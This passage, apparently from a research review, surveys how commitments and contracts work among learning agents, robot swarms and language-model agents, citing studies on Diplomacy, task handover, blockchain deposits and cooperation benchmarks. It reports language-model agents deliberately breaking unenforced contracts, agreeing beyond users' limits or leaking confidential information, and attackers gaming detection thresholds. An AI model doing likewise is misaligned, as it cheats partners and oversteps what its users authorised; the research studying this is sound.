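*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, cites Jackson and Wilkie's result that payments promised by one side alone can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later researchers therefore required players to accept a contract before it took effect.

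*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* uses acceptance without payments. At each step, every agent announces an action, sees the others' announcements, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they carry out the announced actions. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely. This is equivalent to setting F = N in every round, with no possibility of breach.

Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so does nobody ever committing, because an agent gains nothing by committing alone. Agents therefore have to learn that a better proposal can persuade others to join. An agent's proposal affects its reward only through the others' decisions, which ordinary learning treats as part of the environment. The new method has each agent calculate how its proposal changes the others' willingness to commit, using either their actual decision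 rules or its own estimates of them. Agents trained this way earned more than independent learners, agents with reward-transfer contracts and agents advised by a mediator.

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), accepting a contract and following it are separate decisions. A sender that can work out good routes offers a contract to a receiver that may see only its immediate surroundings, then recommends moves. The receiver uses Q-learning to decide whether to accept the contract and PPO to decide whether to follow each recommendation. It also chooses at random 5% of the time, so it sometimes rejects a contract it would normally accept. Han found that such mistakes can stop honest agents from drifting into unconditional cooperation. Learning agents make these mistakes automatically while they explore, but nobody has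 tested whether the benefit carries over to them.

### Breaking deals in Diplomacy

The contracts in *Get It in Writing* change the agents' rewards directly, so no agent can withhold a reward it agreed to transfer. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that can break their agreements. The agents play Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and often need each other's help to advance. Players can negotiate before each move, but the rules don't require them to keep their agreements.

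Kramár and colleagues began with agents that had learned to play without talking. They let the agents make deals by either promising not to attack each other on the next turn or agreeing on exactly which moves both would make. The agents simulated the likely results of possible deals and looked for ones that benefited both sides. When deals were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and those that could promise peace won up to 1.56 times as often.

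Once agents could break deals, those that always complied did badly. Agents that assumed their partners would keep their word, and then chose the best move for themselves, won two or three times as often. This fits the prediction that fake committers do well when δ is too small.

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences against cheating. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone that had cheated them. Others, called sanctioning agents, spent the rest of the game trying to reduce the cheat's chance of winning as well as increase their own. Refusing further deals greatly reduced the advantage of cheating. Sanctions worked even better, and when sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than cheats. A group of agents can therefore impose an effective penalty for breach without an outside enforcer, if enough of its members take part.

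A more selective cheat did slightly better. Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent to break its first deal only when it had much to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. Against six sanctioning agents, it kept 99.8% of its peace promises and 99.7% of its agreements on exact moves. With peace promises, it still won 1.7% more often than each opponent, or roughly 14.5% of games compared with 14.3%.

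The compliance rate alone makes this agent look better than it is. In games where it broke a peace promise, it did so around turn 82 on average, and those games lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of them, although part of that success must come from waiting until it was in a strong position. The basic evolutionary models leave out this kind of selective cheating. Operators who monitor agreements should therefore record the stakes of each breach as well as the number of breaches.

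Sanctioning also hurts the agents that do it, so they may have an incentive to stop. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to stable. They also kept the agents' underlying playing strategies fixed after the initial training. The experiments therefore show what a cheat can learn when its opponents keep punishing it, but not whether the opponents would keep punishing it if they were learning too.

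### Who would pay to propose?

The prediction that ε must be low is untested for learning agents, because agents in these experiments lose no reward by arranging an agreement. Christoffersen and colleagues give only one agent the right to propose, so the others never choose whether to propose or leave it to someone else. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, every agent proposes at every step without penalty. Diplomacy agents also talk without penalty, although they can settle on only one deal per turn when agreeing on exact moves.

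The limit on ε may differ for agents that learn. If a proposer in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 always meets the same commitment free-rider, the proposer earns 1 − ε and its partner earns 1. An imitator would copy the partner, and both would then earn 0. A learner would compare 1 − ε with the 0 it gets when it stops proposing, so it would keep proposing as long as ε was below 1. The corresponding limit for imitators in a well-mixed population is 0.67.

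If both partners learn, each would rather let the other propose. This would be a smaller version of the robots' original problem, with proposing as the worse role. Sharing ε would remove the conflict, as it does in the evolutionary models. A direct test would let either agent propose, deduct ε from the proposer's payoff, and set ε between 0.67 and 1, where the predictions for imitators and learners differ.

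## How are commitments built into software agents and robots?

To run such a test, an engineer has to turn ε from a number in a payoff matrix into something an agent actually spends. The models' other quantities need working parts too:

| Quantity | What implements it | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement cost (ε) | Proposals, replies and the wait for an answer | Seconds, messages, battery charge |
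| Breach payment (δ) | A deposit the agent forfeits or a privilege it loses | Tokens, voting weight, membership |
| Role compensation (θ) | A side payment when a task or a piece of information changes hands | Tokens or money |
| Participation threshold (F) | A quorum the members must reach before a decision takes effect | Number of agents or share of deposits |

None of the systems below has all four parts. Two of the most detailed have no breach payment, because their designers assume the agents share a goal.

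### One commitment from request to breach

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes RCM, a method for agents built on language models to hand tasks to one another without a central planner. RCM extends the older theory of commitments and conventions. Each handover has a record of what the two agents agreed, the commitment's current state, and what each agent is responsible for in that state. The agreement includes a version number, the desired outcome, the condition that starts the work, the test for completion, permissions, a budget and a deadline.

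Nguyen and colleagues tested RCM only on software agents, but delivery robots make the steps easier to follow. Suppose robot A's battery is failing, so it asks robot B to carry a parcel from a street corner to a customer by noon.

A's proposal creates a record in the state "requested". B owes nothing yet, but A is already responsible for following up. B may ask for changes, such as a deadline of 12:30, and each change produces a new version. When B accepts the current version, the record becomes "agreed". If B tries to accept an old version, it gets an error that identifies the current one.

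B doesn't have to do anything until A reaches the corner with the parcel. The record then becomes "detached", a term from the logic of commitments for a duty that has become active. When B reports that it has set off, the state changes to "executing". On the way, B reports progress and problems such as a closed street. These reports don't change the state, but they give A time to react.

At the door, B submits evidence, perhaps a photo and a code from the customer. A checks it against the agreed test and marks the record "discharged" if it passes. Failing the test does not count as a breach, since B may still have more to do.

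A commitment can end in four other ways. A can cancel it if the terms allow, release B without recording a fault, or let it expire at the deadline. If A verifies that B didn't deliver a result on time or broke a constraint, the record becomes "violated". A then closes the record and can offer the parcel to robot C, while work that didn't depend on B continues.

B faces no penalty for the breach. RCM also leaves A to verify the outcome, because A handed over the task. That is reasonable for agents with a shared mission, but a rival firm could reject good evidence to avoid paying. Rivals would need a neutral verifier and a deposit, although the record would already specify what to check.

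### Does keeping such records improve results?

Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of 16 agents that ran either Qwen3-4B, a small open model, or GPT-5.4, a larger one from OpenAI. They used two collections of practical tasks, Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live, and divided the tools so that no agent could finish a task alone. They compared RCM with ten other methods, including fixed workflows, learned workflows, debate, and sending every message to every agent.

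| Tasks | Model | RCM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| Claw-Eval | GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 |

RCM's extra procedure did little harm on mathematics and coding problems, which require no handovers. With GPT-5.4, RCM tied for first place on one test and came 1.5 points behind on the other.

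RCM's agents also handled failures better. With GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval, they reported every failed action and changed course after 99% of them, and 67% of those changes solved or bypassed the problem. Agents using GPTSwarm, one of the learned workflows, changed course almost as often, but only 32.5% of their changes worked.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed or changed one part of RCM at a time, again with GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval:

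| Version | Task score |
|---|---|
| Full RCM | 72.8 |
| Only the most relevant agent receives the task at first | 61.5 |
| No links between commitments that depend on each other | 60.8 |
| No stated responsibility for the agent handing over a task | 60.4 |
| No lifecycle states | 56.6 |
| No stated responsibility for the agent taking on a task | 50.4 |
| No message protocol | 46.7 |

Every part of RCM helped. Full RCM starts by giving the task to all 16 agents. When only the most relevant agent received it first (second row), the score fell below the 66.5 of AgentVerse, the best alternative. Some of RCM's lead over other methods may therefore come from how widely it announces a task.

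The tests also show why adding automatic fines would be risky. Nguyen and colleagues applied RCM's monitoring method to records of failed runs. With GPT-5.4, it scored 66 out of 100 for identifying the responsible agent, but only 15 for identifying both the agent and its error. The other methods in the comparison scored lower, but a system that relied on RCM's method to confiscate deposits would still make many mistakes.

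### Commitments that agents can execute

In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), messages state how the work is divided, in a form that a program can check and carry out. In one example, two agents in the building game Minecraft have to supply a crafting table. Agent A knows what the customer ordered, but only agent B knows which agent the rules require to make it.

Agent A's proposal lists the steps it will take and the steps it wants agent B to take. For instance, A might propose to hand over planks, after which B will make a table and put it in the customer's chest. B can accept, reject or make a counteroffer. A fixed program forms the commitment only if the items and quantities in the two lists match and no steps wait on each other in a circle.

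Under the resulting commitment, A owes B the planks, and B owes the finished table only after a check of B's inventory shows that the planks have arrived. A's failure to deliver therefore can't put B in breach.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model to coordinate in three formats. Each format completed all 128 test tasks, but the time needed to reach a commitment differed:

| Format | Tokens generated | Median time to commitment |
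|---|---|---|
| Compact code | 79 | 2.27 s |
| Same content in JSON, a common data format | 268 | 7.07 s |
| Free-form dialogue | 266 | 7.13 s |

The JSON messages were as structured as the compact ones but took about as long as dialogue, so the compact format saved time by being brief. With a larger model from DeepSeek, the compact format completed all 768 tasks and dialogue completed 766. The mean time to commitment was 4.29 seconds with the compact format and 6.17 seconds with dialogue.

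These times directly measure ε, and a rough calculation suggests that both are low enough. An agent that receives no message cannot tell a task's two versions apart, so by guessing it would succeed at most half the time and need at least two attempts per success on average. Each attempt takes about 23 seconds, so agreeing first saves roughly that much. The arrangement cost is then about 10% of the gain with compact messages and 31% with dialogue, compared with a limit of 67% for proposers in the donation game. The comparison is loose, because these agents share a goal and neither would gain by leaving the other to propose.

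On types of task that the model had not seen in training, agents that committed to several steps at a time also succeeded more often (98.1%) than agents that committed to one step at a time (91.3%). They made about a third fewer decisions, too. But nothing in these Minecraft worlds changed unexpectedly, so the experiment did not measure the drawbacks of having to revise a long commitment.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the receiver needs a language model by replacing the model with a fixed rule that carried out the requested steps. The agents formed the same commitments and took 0.3 to 0.8 seconds less. Task success changed by at most three trials.

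The most useful result for a designer is that agents can fail by keeping agreements that were wrong from the start. In one test, the proposer received misleading feedback about which agent should make the table. The agents formed commitments in 403 of 480 trials, kept all 403, and never completed the original task. In another test, a model had to choose the assignment from a written description. Of the 2,198 failures after agents had committed, 2,181 came from keeping the wrong commitment and 17 from poor execution. A breach payment would have prevented none of those 2,181 failures, because no agent broke an agreement. The evolutionary models don't include this problem, since their agents always know which agreement to make.

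### How much should it cost to drop a task?

In the one-shot models, a breach creates no new value for the pair, so a very high δ does no harm. But real agents may have a good reason to leave, such as a more urgent job.

*Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* proposes contracts that either party may leave by paying the other a set penalty. The alternative, a contract that lists every event that could change the deal, is often impractical for software agents because there are too many possible events and the parties can't both observe all of them. With a set penalty, an agent doesn't have to prove why it is leaving.

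Suppose robot A would lose 2 if robot B left their deal, and B would earn 3 more from an outside job than from keeping the deal. If the penalty δ that B pays A for leaving is 2, B leaves and still gains 1, while A is no worse off. If δ is 4, B stays and that gain of 1 is lost. The best penalty here equals A's loss, and that level also removes most of the incentive for false claims.

If both robots have better offers, each would rather wait for the other to leave first, because the one that leaves pays the other 2. Sandholm and Lesser show that contracts with exit penalties can still raise both parties' expected payoffs. In later work by Bo An and Lesser (2011), agents negotiate the penalty along with the price, whereas most of the evolutionary models fix the penalty δ in advance.

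Robotics was slow to adopt contracts that can be broken for a penalty. In *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2005) surveyed systems in which robots bid for tasks, and listed contract breaches with appropriate penalties among the main unsolved challenges.

### Physical robots that trade tasks

That survey includes TraderBots, which Dias, Zinck and colleagues tested in *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments* on three wheeled robots that had to visit 23 places. The robots bid for places in auctions and could resell them. A robot that lost the use of its laser scanner sold all its tasks, at a loss if necessary. This loss works more like role compensation than a fine, since the robot pays another to take over an unattractive job.

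The robots travelled 121 metres on average when everything worked, and 140 metres when one robot partly failed. When the experimenters blocked 60% of messages, the distance rose to 162 metres. If a robot accepted a task but its acknowledgement got lost, both it and the seller did the task. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

When a robot broke down completely, the others took about 100 seconds to reassign its tasks because they couldn't tell a broken robot from a disconnected one. A fine for silence would have the same problem, since it would penalize a robot with a blocked radio as much as one that had abandoned its job.

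*Decentralized Allocation of Tasks with Temporal and Precedence Constraints*, by Nunes, McIntire and Gini, extends robot auctions to tasks with time limits and a required order. Their method also handles delays and failures, and they tested it in simulation and on physical robots. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, by Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues (2023), applies side payments to robots that have different owners and buy information from one another.

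None of the physical trials described here includes a fine for dropping an accepted task, though physical robots have lost tokens for sending false reports.

### Physical robots that lose tokens

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) had 24 small robots estimate what share of a floor was white. The robots maintained a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single robot can alter. It ran a smart contract, a program that all the robots execute and whose result they all accept. Each report required tokens. The contract gave tokens to robots whose reports were close to the group's estimate and none to outliers, so a robot that kept sending false values eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer report.

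A quarter of the floor was white, but nine robots always reported 0%. The median error still stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average would have been off by about 9 points if all robots had reported equally often. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times on physical robots. They tested larger swarms (up to 120 robots) and runs of up to ten hours only in simulation.

A robot that knows how a smart contract detects false reports can cheat without losing its tokens. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. The contract rejected reports more than 0.10 from the group's average, but malicious robots reported values 0.09 below the average, kept their tokens and gradually pulled the estimate towards zero.

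Zakir and colleagues therefore let the robots vote on which members to expel. Each robot uses its own private method to draw up a list of suspects, and the smart contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can't vote until they have contributed a certain number of valid estimates.

In the hardest simulated test, two malicious robots arrived for every robot expelled. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates before voting, the malicious share rose as high as 80% but fell below a third after the arrivals stopped. When newcomers needed only one, malicious robots gained votes early, expelled honest members and stayed in control. Honest robots were also expelled in the more successful runs. Physical tests were limited to four runs with eight robots, one run for each combination of settings.

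The waiting period helps make expulsion a real penalty, because a firm that sends its robot back under a new name has to earn the right to vote again. But keeping the criteria private weakens the commitment, because the parties to an agreement should know in advance what counts as a breach. Here, a firm can't know whether unusual but honest readings will get its robot expelled.

### Deposits and a quorum

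*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines forfeitable deposits with a quorum. In the paper, 12 physical robots agreed on the colour of a landmark, and each had to deposit a fixed fraction of its tokens with every report. A decision required deposits equal to two-thirds of what the whole swarm could deposit, and the side with more deposits then took the other side's.

The two-thirds rule balances two risks. Let q be the quorum and a the attackers' share of the tokens. Attackers can block a decision by abstaining if a is greater than 1 − q. They can win one if they hold more than half of the deposits counted, which requires a to be greater than q/2. The swarm is safe from both only if a is below the smaller of these limits:

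| Quorum q | Attackers can block above | Attackers can win above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 33% |
| 4/5 | 20% | 40% |

A high quorum F discourages refusal in the public goods models because refusers also lose out if they block the project. But an attacker may want the project to fail, and a very high quorum makes it easier to block.

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 physical trials with up to four attackers, and the swarm never accepted a false result. One or two attackers increased the time to agree by less than half, but three or four increased it sharply. The trials stopped after the first agreement on the landmark, so they show that the quorum works but not how lost deposits affect later decisions.

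Pacheco and colleagues studied the longer-term effect in 400 simulated trials with four attackers among 12 robots, the most the quorum can withstand. In five trials, the attackers gained more than 60% of the tokens. In most of the others, they lost influence, and the average time to reach an agreement fell from 6 to 3.7 minutes after about five agreements.

The system can also create new tokens for the winning side after each agreement, which penalises robots that abstain. In some of the simulations, each agreement created new tokens equal to a third of the original supply. At that rate, four attackers that start with 33% of the tokens and never vote would hold 12.5% after five agreements. With no new tokens, they would lose nothing by abstaining. As in Han's model of institutional incentives, rewards affect agents that fines do not. Here the rewards also act as a fine on robots that abstain,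 because the value of a token depends on how many the others have.

A weakness of setting deposits as a fraction of an agent's holdings is that they shrink as the agent loses tokens, although a false report may do just as much harm. If the fraction is one-third, a robot that loses five deposits in a row has about 13% of its original tokens left, so its next deposit is about 13% as large as its first.

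### What makes a commitment credible in software?

An escrow account holds money until the parties meet an agreed condition. In the technology game, it prevents an agent from taking the better role and then withholding θ, because the money has already left that agent's control. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney (2026) simulated a similar arrangement in which customers set money aside for each task and a provider received it after verified success. All 64 tasks succeeded, so the simulation did not test what happens when a task fails.

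Escrow secures the payment but doesn't establish whether the provider did the work. It also protects a party only if the other party has made a deposit. If a customer deposits the price and the provider deposits nothing, the provider can still abandon the job without a penalty.

When an agent is copied in one of Gurney's arrangements, the copy inherits the original's standing commitment but not its money. A firm could use such a rule to leave an obligation with a copy that has no money to lose. Requiring a separate deposit for each commitment would prevent this.

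A smart contract can release money or confiscate a deposit without relying on any one party's goodwill. However, it can only act on the data it receives, and the computers that run it can't check physical events directly, which is known as the oracle problem. Swarm Oracle reduces this problem by having many robots check, but that doesn't help if most of them see nothing. If a robot reports a landmark that doesn't exist, the others can't confirm it and may only be able to drop the claim after a time limit.

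Physical actions can also fall outside the contract. In Pacheco and colleagues' study, some attackers stood side by side in front of the landmark, blocking the others' view. They slowed agreement about as much as attackers that combined false reports with abstention, but lost their tokens more slowly. A delivery robot could likewise keep every promise about the pavement but still park in front of a rival's charging station.

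Inspectable code lets an agent's partner see what the agent will do before they play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two firms could submit programs that cooperate if the other program is identical and defect otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and a firm that submitted anything else would face defection, so neither firm needs a breach payment. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that the approach runs into difficulty if a party can't inspect all of the code or if someone can change it afterwards.

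Trusted execution environments address the second difficulty. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program is running, a procedure called remote attestation. According to Schlegel and Sun, they can also guarantee that an agent deletes information after a negotiation. A delivery firm could then reveal how urgent its parcel is without rivals exploiting that information the next day.

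Researchers have broken into trusted execution environments by observing side effects such as memory access patterns. Even a secure environment can't show that a robot's camera is clean or that its wheels moved as the program instructed. For an agent built on a language model, attestation can prove which model is running, but a partner can't tell from the model's billions of parameters whether the agent will keep its commitments.

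The practical choice for delivery robots would be to promise things others can measure. A promise to leave the pavement free between 9:00 and 9:05 is easy to check with a camera or a location record, unlike a promise to take the fastest reasonable route. If the important action can't be observed, a designer can pay for the result instead, but the robot then bears the risk of delays it didn't cause.

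### Do these systems test the evolutionary models?

None of this work uses or tests an evolutionary model. RCM and GenCoord take their idea of commitment from the tradition of Jennings and Singh, while the robot experiments draw on auctions, blockchains and research on fault tolerance. The robot experiments' deposits and quorums resemble δ and F. However, the experimenters decide which robots are honest, and no robot changes its strategy because another earns more. None of the experiments includes a commitment free-rider.

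Swarm Oracle comes closest, because successful robots gain voting weight at the expense of unsuccessful ones, much as successful strategies spread through a population. Robots succeed by being in the majority, so either side can gain more weight once it starts winning. In five simulated trials, attackers took over this way. But the robots' programs stay the same and only their influence changes, so the experiments can't show whether honest programs would spread among firms that were free to choose.

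## Do agents built on language models make and keep useful agreements?

The robots in those trials ran fixed programs, but an agent built on a language model can decide whether to keep each agreement it makes. It can also read an unfamiliar offer, bargain over it and draft its own terms. Several research groups tested these abilities in 2026. Their agents nearly always reached an agreement when they had the chance, but often broke it when nothing enforced it.

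### Contracts that nobody enforces

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 simulated weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Ingredient prices could change and food could spoil. There was no enforcement, so a party that broke the contract owed nothing. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol and were instructed to maximise their own utility. They agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations.

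To compare the models' compliance on equal terms, Sajja and colleagues then gave each one 180 ready-made contracts and a partner program that kept its side for as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that complied. Ogbo and colleagues' model of the technology game leaves out players who cheat this way, by playing their role as agreed and then keeping the money. Among suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. The complying program failed to deliver in 3% of games because of bad luck.

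Difficult terms don't explain these breaches. Where prices and deliveries were uncertain, the models broke contracts about as often when a careful supplier could meet the terms 95% of the time as when it could meet them only 55% of the time. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

Breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games when the prompt told agents not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again. But the agents earned less, and with both instructions the suppliers earned much less than the complying program. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave the instructions out, and competition between owners could make them rare. A breach payment doesn't have this weakness because it changes what the owner earns. The average gain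 from cheating as a customer was only about 6%, so a deposit equal to the last payment would probably be enough.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, report more broadly that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of cases across six one-shot games. This evidence is weaker because the researchers made the promises, then told each model what it had announced and let it choose its real move. They tested every possible announcement, including foolish ones, and an agent that abandons a foolish plan can help itself without harming anybody. When breaking the promise would benefit the agent at the group's expense, the models broke it 38.4% of the time.

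An agent can also agree to something it has no right to promise. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), agents bargained on behalf of users who had set limits on what they would accept. Of the 13,755 agreements, 48% went beyond the user's limit, lacked an approval the user had asked for, or involved a leak of confidential information. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B to 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines a related problem, in which agents promise things their setup gives them no means to deliver. The evolutionary models exclude both problems by treating an agent and its owner as one party and assuming the agent can do what it promises. A breach payment would compensate the partner in either case, but it can deter an agent only if the agent can detect that it lacks the authority or means to keep its promise.

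### Contracts that take effect automatically

*CoopEval* tested contracts whose payments the game carries out by itself, and compared them with three other ways of sustaining cooperation:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record. A second version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
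- Under mediation, players may hand their move to a mediator, which follows a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- Under a contract, players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played every combination of partners three times and made more than 50,000 decisions. Their instructions were to maximise their own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

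| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best at first, although their lead over mediation is only about as large as its statistical uncertainty. The last column shows the result of 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more become more common. By then, repetition, mediation and contracts all bring the population close to full cooperation, so the ranking disappears. According to *CoopEval*, contracts led at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to let the mediator choose their move, and the replicator dynamics make such models rare.

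Selection here represents operators switching to a better model. The models don't learn between games. If weak models stay in use for years, because they are cheap or their owners don't compare results, the first column is the better guide.

The poor result for reputation in *CoopEval* does not count against the approach in *Words are not Wind*, where observers judge agents only on agreements that both sides accepted. *CoopEval*'s reputation games have no agreements, so an agent that defects against a known cheat gets the same mark on its record as any other defector. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The experiments did not test whether the models would judge broken agreements more sensibly.

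Under the contract mechanism, every agent drafts a contract, all of them vote, and the players then decide whether to accept the winner. Most drafts set a penalty large enough to offset the gain from not cooperating. In the public goods game, a player gains 0.5 by withholding a contribution of 1, but 94% of the drafts made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. The figure was 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game, the only one of the four games in which the players have different roles, was harder. Success rates there were 50% to 67% for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 83%.

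### Formal terms and ordinary language

In *CoopEval*, a contract covers a single move. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a longer task called CT-Bench. Two agents cross a 4 × 4 board, and entering a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

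In the main version, agents can't swap chips and can only make non-binding promises to pay for some of each other's later moves. Without contracts, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

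- A tile contract lists particular squares and who will pay for each. A program transfers the chips, and an agent that can't pay scores zero for the whole game.
- A points contract transfers up to 20 points from an agent to its partner when the agent reaches the goal. A program carries this out too, but the contract doesn't oblige anyone to pay for a move.
- A natural-language contract is the negotiation itself. At each move, another language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

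Wyse and colleagues had each of six models play a copy of itself on 80 boards, once per contract type, or five times for GPT-4.1. All six models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well newer models would bargain.

| Contract | Share of the highest possible joint score | Both agents reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Tile | 89% | 79% |
| Points | 78% | 62% |
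| Natural language | 75% | 57% |

Only the tile contract clearly helped, and natural-language contracts did harm on boards where each agent needed the other. On those boards, both agents reached the goal in 79% of games with a tile contract, 61% without a contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

The model that interpreted the conversations made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so it did not cause the problem. The negotiated terms were no worse either, since agents under both kinds of contract agreed to cover about 1.3 squares each, although each needed two. With a tile contract, they usually noticed the gap and offered an average of 3.0 further deals per game, compared with only 1.4 with a natural-language contract. When agents with a natural-language contract turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under tile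 contracts.

An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than no contract if the parties treat it as complete. Missing squares may be easier to spot in a list than in a long conversation. This is another reason for delivery robots to use short, structured commitment records, which also save time.

### When one side can manage alone

On 40 of the boards, the red agent could reach the goal alone but the blue agent couldn't. Without a contract, no pair on these boards ended with both agents better off than if they had never dealt with each other. With contracts, 6% to 10% of pairs did. Tile contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger agent's.

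A deal that benefits both agents is easy to construct. Suppose the red agent can finish alone with 70 points, and the blue agent needs one red chip to finish. If the red agent supplies the chip, its score drops to 65 and the blue agent's rises from 0 to 75. Any payment from blue to red of between 5 and 75 points leaves both better off.

The fair split from the technology game would not work here, because when one side has a better alternative to a deal, the compensation has to reflect it. Equal payoffs would require a payment of exactly 5, which would give the red agent the same 70 points it could earn alone, so it would have no reason to sign. This problem does not arise for Ogbo and colleagues' proposers and acceptors when both options are otherwise the same, because two firms that both take the high option without a deal earn equal amounts.

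The contracts also made good deals hard to write. A tile contract guarantees help, but the weaker agent can only cover squares in return, so the stronger agent has to find a new route that uses them. A points contract guarantees that points are transferred, but the help given in exchange still depends on promises that agents can break. None of the three forms lets an agent exchange points for guaranteed help. When Wyse and colleagues let agents swap chips on the spot, both agents did better than alone on 20% of these boards. They needed no contract because an immediate exchange leaves nothing to enforce.

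Bargaining power also affected the terms. The red agent always opened the negotiations, and under points contracts it secured about 60% of the points even when neither agent was stronger. As the stronger agent, GPT-4.1 gained a net 12.9 points if it could see how much its partner depended on it, and 5.1 if it couldn't. Under tile contracts, the division was usually close to equal. Whether agents trade in points or tiles may therefore influence how evenly they share. The evolutionary models cannot capture this effect because they fix the terms in advance.

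### Fifteen depositors and one bank

Agreements among larger groups raise the question of whether enough members will take part. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated three financial problems in which agents do well if enough of them commit their money. In a bank run, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each withdrawal makes staying riskier for the others. In debt rollover, eight creditors decide in turn whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose assets mature later. In crowdfunding, a project needs pledges from 14 of 15 investors.

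Fu and colleagues compared a baseline, in which agents could not communicate or make agreements, with three kinds of commitment. Under compensated commitments, the bank, borrower or founder offers to pay agents that promise to stay. Under signed agreements, the bank, borrower or founder asks for the same promise without payment. Under coalitions, the depositors, creditors or investors join a group of their own. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, played each combination of setting and condition five times, for 420 runs. All the agents in a run used the same model.

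| | Bank survives | Borrower repays everyone | Project launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Compensated commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Signed agreements | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

All three kinds of commitment helped in all three settings. In crowdfunding, compensated commitments launched the most projects, but coalitions produced the highest total payoff because their projects launched after 1.3 rounds on average instead of 3.3. When Fu and colleagues reran four of the models under better and worse financial conditions, coalitions were still the best choice for the bank, and signed agreements were still the best choice for the borrower.

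The bank's accounts help to explain why payment did less for it than unpaid promises. With the published figures, the bank stays solvent if depositors withdraw no more than 8.48 of their 15 units. It is therefore safe once depositors holding 6.52 units have committed to stay. But the bank counts the compensation it has promised as debt. If it pays s for each unit committed, the committed amount L has to satisfy:

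L ≥ 6.52/(1 − 4.6s)

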